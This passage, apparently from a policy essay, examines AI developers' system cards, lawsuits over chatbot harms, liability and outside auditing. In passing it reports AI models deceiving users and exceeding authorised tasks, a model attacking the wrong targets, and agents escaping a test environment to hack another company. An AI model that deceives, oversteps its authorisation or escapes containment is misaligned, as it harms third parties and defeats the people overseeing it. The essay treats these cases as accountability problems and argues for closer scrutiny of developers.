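A sceptic can reply that the owners of the systems might have exposed the break-ins anyway, which is fair. A sceptic can also reply that a frightening report advertises a powerful product. That argument is more convincing for a system card's claim that a model is extremely good at finding security flaws than for an admission that it attacked the wrong targets, since few customers want to buy a model that does that. The assessment was also a separate report, written after something had gone wrong, so it is better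 evidence of Anthropic's candour than of how reliable its system cards are before a release.

OpenAI's card for its classifier of child abuse images contains another unflattering disclosure, that the classifier does much worse on images tagged as Black. This disclosure concerns harm to a particular group, so candour of this kind isn't limited to catastrophic risk.

### Has a document changed a decision?

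Facebook's civil rights audit was candid but changed few identifiable decisions. In the clearest recent case of a changed decision, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

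OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is good evidence that its tests affected what it released. A company that ran its tests only for show would have released the model and described its faults tactfully. However, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers would not want an assistant that lies to them or goes beyond its instructions. The delay was also short, as a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

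The case is weaker evidence for system cards as documents, because OpenAI acted on internal test results that the public learned about from a newspaper. Developers usually publish a system card with a release, so readers mostly see tests that the model passed or did not fail badly enough to block its release. The tests that matter most to a company's decisions may therefore be the least likely to appear in a card. An occasional report on a model that a company decided not to release would do more to answer the charge of ethics-washing than much longer cards for released models.

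The strongest form of the charge, that system cards and the tests behind them are just for show, does not fit Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026. Both companies have published facts that damaged them, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. A weaker version has decent support: companies announce the promises they strengthen more readily than the ones they weaken, and they keep control of tests and thresholds that somebody else should probably set. Neither conclusion necessarily applies to other developers. xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu examined, and most makers of models on Hugging Face have never faced this kind of scrutiny.

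### Sincerity and remedy

A developer could meet all of these tests by publishing precise claims in its card, having an outsider check them, and delaying the model because of what it found. But a man whom the chatbot falsely described as a convicted criminal would still have nobody to question, even if the card honestly reported how often the model invents facts about people.

An insincere document can also be useful to a harmed person. If a company publicly claims to test its software for discrimination but never does, a lawyer can quote the claim in court, and American regulators can treat it as a deceptive business practice. The warning about poor photographs that helped Robert Williams's lawyers came from a bid for a police contract. It made no difference to his case whether DataWorks wrote it out of concern for people like him or to protect itself from blame.

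## Was accountability to harmed people lost, moved or never achieved?

The fourth premise is that people harmed by AI have lost accountability as developers turned to documents about catastrophic risk. There are three ways to read the evidence. Harmed people may have lost accountability they had around 2020. They may still have it, but from courts, outside researchers and the organisations that use AI rather than from developers. Or they may never have had much of it.

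### Did catastrophic risk take the staff and the money?

Critics who think accountability was lost usually point to budgets. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handle harms from current systems. Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson is a sociologist who had led the White House's science office. They accepted that companies should work on the safety of advanced AI, but thought the technical agenda was too narrow even for that, because a system's dangers also depend on the people and institutions around it.

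If safety research did displace the older teams, a harmed person may have lost both a table of error rates and the employee who would have read her complaint.

The known reasons for the cuts don't fit this explanation well. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off what remained of its ethics and society team. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023) reports that a manager had told the team months earlier about intense pressure from above to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

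OpenAI's staff working on catastrophic risk seem to have been rushed too. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, quotes the team that tests for such risks as admitting that its work on GPT-4o was "squeezed" before the launch in May 2024. Days after the launch, a leader of another team, which worked on preventing catastrophe from future systems, resigned and complained that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. The plaintiffs also blame the launch date for contradictory rules on how ChatGPT should respond to talk of suicide. Plaintiffs select facts that support their case, but if these are accurate, both kinds of safety work lost time because of the launch, not because of each other.

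The best evidence of displacement comes from campaigners. In November 2026, four consumer and online safety nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from those models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Given their focus, some of that other work would probably have helped people with ordinary grievances.

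They also had a legal reason to say this. Private plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and the state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that diverted staff time can count as such a loss. It is also unclear how much of the time was spent on catastrophic risk, since the suit also concerns cyberattacks that have already happened. So there is some evidence that catastrophic risk drew effort away from harmed people, but the evidence is stronger for the groups that speak for those people than for the companies.

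The argument about budgets also assumes that safety work is separate from work on present harms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dispute this, because their review found much safety research on current systems. They warn that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers with other interests, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the forecasts resist safety measures in general. Their evidence comes from research papers, so it doesn't show how companies divide their staff. But self-harm is a good example of their point, because developers test for it as part of safety work and the victims are individual users.

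### Courts, researchers and the organisations that use AI

Much activity outside the developers' own documents supports the view that accountability has moved. Colorado's new law will make employers and landlords explain their use of AI to the people they reject, and outsiders already report on bias far more thoroughly than developers do. Most of the activity is in the courts. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, in what its attorney general called the first such suit by a state. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes those complaints and five by private plaintiffs. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three suits over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health.

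A court has all the powers that Bovens's definition requires. It can make a developer hand over records and answer questions, judge its conduct and order it to pay, powers that no model card has ever given anyone.

But harmed people were using the courts before the early documents existed, so "moved" is not quite the right word. The ACLU brought its case over Idaho's cuts to disability benefits in 2012, six years before the first datasheet paper. The recent suits against OpenAI also seem to draw more on suits against social media companies than on AI ethics. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta had just settled.

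Courts also hear only some complaints. A family is most likely to find a lawyer if the injury is severe and the defendant is rich. A job applicant whom a chatbot unfairly marked down may have lost a few months' pay and have no proof of why. An attorney general might take up the case if thousands of applicants were harmed the same way, but the applicant couldn't force a lawsuit or choose what it asked for.

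Outside researchers don't owe harmed people an answer either, and they can't find everything out. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report authoritatively on where their training data came from, what a model cost and how they treated its content moderators. An outsider can test whether a chatbot ranks applicants differently when only their names change, but can't discover whose private photographs a company used for training unless someone there discloses it.

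### How much was there to lose?

The early documents gave little help to people harmed by AI. Most model cards on Hugging Face had no section on limitations, and few New York employers posted the audits that the city's hiring law requires. Robert Williams's complaint cites no model card, so his case would probably have gone much the same way without these formats.

Some outside audits of the same period changed products, and a few helped people overturn decisions, so "never achieved" is too strong for them. Documents may also have prevented harm without anyone noticing, for example if a company read a model card and decided not to buy a bad classifier.

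A better reply to this reading is that harmed people lost a tool that was still being developed. Model cards were only a few years old when general-purpose models became dominant, and lawyers take time to learn how to use a new kind of evidence. If developers had gone on to publish error rates for each group, lawyers might now be quoting them regularly.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on developers filling in the hard parts of the card, and most weren't doing so before catastrophic risk became a major subject.

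"Never achieved" fits the evidence best for documents. More broadly, harmed people can still seek accountability through the courts, where they face most of the old obstacles and a new kind of defendant.

### The defence of assurance

Assurance may be the right tool for frontier models even if it gives harmed people nothing. A police force's face-recognition program affects the people whose photographs it searches, but a general-purpose model has no such fixed population. It may affect a student, a patient whose doctor used it, and someone who has never heard of it but whose bank was hacked with its help. A developer can't notify all these people in advance or ask them to choose a representative.

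A catastrophe also can't be put right afterwards. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, many victims would be dead and the developer bankrupt long before a court reached a verdict. Somebody therefore has to check the model beforehand on everyone's behalf.

The American economist Steven Shavell gave the general reasoning in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if the company expects victims to sue and can pay for the damage. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $100 million, and it has little financial reason to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would remove the risk. Insurance may not cover the rest of the damage. According to Irreplaceable Education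 Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the four nonprofits filed, Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Shavell also thought that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, which is true of frontier developers. This knowledge gap is a good reason to put auditors inside these companies, as Brundage and colleagues propose, because an auditor who sees the training process and internal tests can narrow it before anything goes wrong.

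The defence is convincing for catastrophic risk, but it covers only part of what these models do. Many of the people a general-purpose model harms can be identified, including users whose conversations the developer has stored. They can sue, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can pay them. Shavell's reasoning favours liability in those cases, so a developer can't cite a possible epidemic to explain why it has no good way to answer a bereaved family.

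An assurer who acts for everyone also gives no particular person a way to ask questions. This matters before a disaster as well as after one, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Advance checks can include the public. In the United States, for example, people who live near a proposed nuclear reactor can ask for a hearing to raise objections before the regulator grants a licence, though they may lose.

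A chatbot has no local residents to consult, and a regulator couldn't hear from a billion users. The regulator could instead hear from consumer groups, unions or patients' organisations before a developer or a government set the thresholds. That would slow things down, and the groups wouldn't agree, but a wider range of people would help answer Lazar and Nelson's question, "on whose terms?"

### A system card in a wrongful-death suit

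The lawsuits against frontier developers suggest that the new documents can be of some use to harmed people. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

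OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The parents do rely on a system card and several other documents that OpenAI published, including the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave.

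| Document | What it contains, according to the complaint | What the parents argue from it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guidelines, 2022 | ChatGPT should refuse requests for self-harm content | OpenAI once had a clear rule |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | ChatGPT should let users feel heard, suggest support and not end the conversation | OpenAI dropped the clear rule five days before it launched GPT-4o |
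| Model Spec, February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of forbidden content but among topics that need extra care | OpenAI weakened the protection again two months before Adam died |
| GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | GPT-4o's scores for handling self-harm: 100% on single prompts, 73.5% in longer conversations | OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts |
| Blog post, August 2025 | Safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations | OpenAI knew about the fault |

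The two scores matter because Adam exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT. A model that passes every single-question test may still fail about a quarter of the tests in which the conversation continues. In the complaint, his parents call this contrast evidence of a "critical defect" in the safety testing. Tech Policy Press also highlighted this point in its account of the suit.

The scores give the parents only limited evidence. The longer tests may also have used harder questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. The card came out almost four months after Adam's death and doesn't establish what OpenAI knew while he was alive. A failure rate also can't show what happened in Adam's conversations, but his family has the conversations themselves. Williams at first lacked that kind of record of an individual case.

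The changes to the Model Spec can also be interpreted another way. A flat refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to, and under the later versions ChatGPT was still supposed to suggest professional help. But the parents' lawyers could make their argument only because OpenAI had published each version, which let them compare old and new rules much as Zhu did with safety frameworks.

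A document written to reassure can therefore help someone contest what happened to them. The card was useful to the family because it gave precise results for an older model as well as GPT-5. A general statement that OpenAI takes self-harm seriously would have been of little use. OpenAI presumably included the older model's results to show that GPT-5 was an improvement, but they also gave the family a measure of how that model failed.

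Companies can also be sued for giving false reassurance. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Its suit relies on a state law against deceptive trade practices, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

### Suing before the catastrophe

In November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They are asking for a court order blocking further development of frontier models before the worst harms happen (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

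Much of their argument draws on statements by the companies' leaders. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and the estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going very badly. It also begins with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's platform.

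According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves, trying to build superintelligence, and releasing systems that hack other people's computers. The article appeared the day after the filing, before any court had ruled on the claims.

The plaintiffs are trying to give the public a forum where somebody can question developers about catastrophic risk in advance, which the defence of assurance leaves out. If the suit succeeded, a judge could make the companies justify their plans in public. It would do little for people already harmed by chatbots, since the plaintiffs want an order about future models, not compensation.

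The quotations are also weaker evidence than the test scores in the Raine case. Amodei's 25% is a guess about the future of AI and doesn't identify a fault in any particular model. A judge may think such warnings too general to justify stopping an industry. The break-ins are more concrete because they concern things specific models did.

Anthropic's warning about insurance comes from the filing for its planned stock-market listing. American law lets investors sue if such a filing leaves out an important risk, so companies tend to describe their risks there more bluntly than in their advertising. The nonprofits could then quote the filing to a court, even though it was written for investors.

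### Will developers publish less?

OpenAI adopted a more realistic test and published an older model's poor result, which later appeared in a wrongful-death suit. A cautious lawyer might tell the next developer to leave old models out of its system card, or to replace numbers with general statements. If many developers took that advice, each successful use of a card in court would make later cards less useful.

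There is some evidence against a strong effect. In November 2026, while nine states were suing it, OpenAI published the unflattering model card for its classifier of child abuse images. Withholding information is risky too. The Raines also accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users about known dangers, and a court can order a company to hand over unpublished internal tests. A jury would probably think worse of a hidden result than of a published one.

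Courts have faced a similar problem with repairs. In most American negligence cases, a plaintiff can't prove a company was at fault by showing that it fixed its product after an accident, because companies might otherwise leave dangerous products alone. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to strict product liability, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. It reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't risk many more injuries and lawsuits just to keep one repair out of evidence. The Raines bring strict liability claims in a California court. But publishing a test differs from making a repair, since a developer can omit a result much more easily than a manufacturer can keep selling a dangerous product.

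A compromise could follow American aviation law, which bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash from suits for damages but lets courts admit the facts its investigators gathered. Legislators could likewise protect a developer's own analysis of why a model failed, while leaving test scores and records of conversations available to victims. They could also require every developer to publish results from the same tests, so that one that disclosed poor results wouldn't look worse than competitors that published nothing.

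### Protected access for outside auditors

Harmed people would gain most from changes that give outsiders a right to ask questions. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji and three colleagues examine how audits work in finance, environmental protection and health, and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and who has to act on the findings.

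An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the first of these can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors were more truthful when they were randomly assigned to factories, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. The factories these auditors inspected also cut their pollution.

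For AI, a public body could accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. The body would need powers to secure access for auditors, which OpenAI currently grants on its own terms. Auditors who work from outside also need protection. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform. Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing and research, which would protect people who follow agreed rules from being sued for that work.

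Such an auditor could investigate how a chatbot treats job applicants even if the developer had never promised anything about it. A rejected applicant would still need a way to report the problem to the auditor.

### Harm reports and notice

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini, deals with that problem. They surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic audits and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended, among other things, that organisations notify people subject to automated decisions, that people have a standard way to report harm and get a response, and that auditors involve those most likely to be harmed.

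A person could send a short report to a public office, saying which system she thinks was involved and what it did to her. The office would pass it to the company, set a deadline for a reply and look for similar reports. Ten complaints about one hiring tool might lead to an audit that no single complaint would justify. California's existing channel for public reports covers only a narrow list of catastrophic incidents.

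Notice works differently for general-purpose models. People typing into ChatGPT already know they are using it, so a notice saying so tells them nothing new. Notice of faults found later would help them more, like a carmaker's letter to owners about defective brakes. If a developer learned that a model had given dangerous answers about medicines for three weeks, it could contact the users who had asked about them. But it would have to search private conversations to find those users, which many would dislike, and it couldn't reach people harmed by someone else's use of the model, who would depend on the reporting office.

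### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Outsiders sometimes find a fault in an AI system before they know of anyone it has harmed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers copy the software industry, where people who find security holes have established ways to report them. It calls for standard reports, protection from lawsuits for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

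Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot invents criminal records for people with certain surnames. Her report would name the model version, list the questions she asked and state how often the fault appeared, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The developer would try to reproduce the fault and agree on a publication date with her. A coordinating body would send the report to other developers, whose models may have the same fault, and to companies that had built products on the original model.

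*Gender Shades* had to set up a similar procedure of its own. A permanent system would make that kind of work easier for people less skilled at publicity. It would have to accept reports of discrimination and false accusations as well as security holes, or harmed people would gain little from it.

The developer might correct the fault within weeks, much faster than a court could act. But the correction wouldn't compensate a man with one of those surnames if an employer had already believed the chatbot. He would still need a legal claim, and he could use the published report as evidence.
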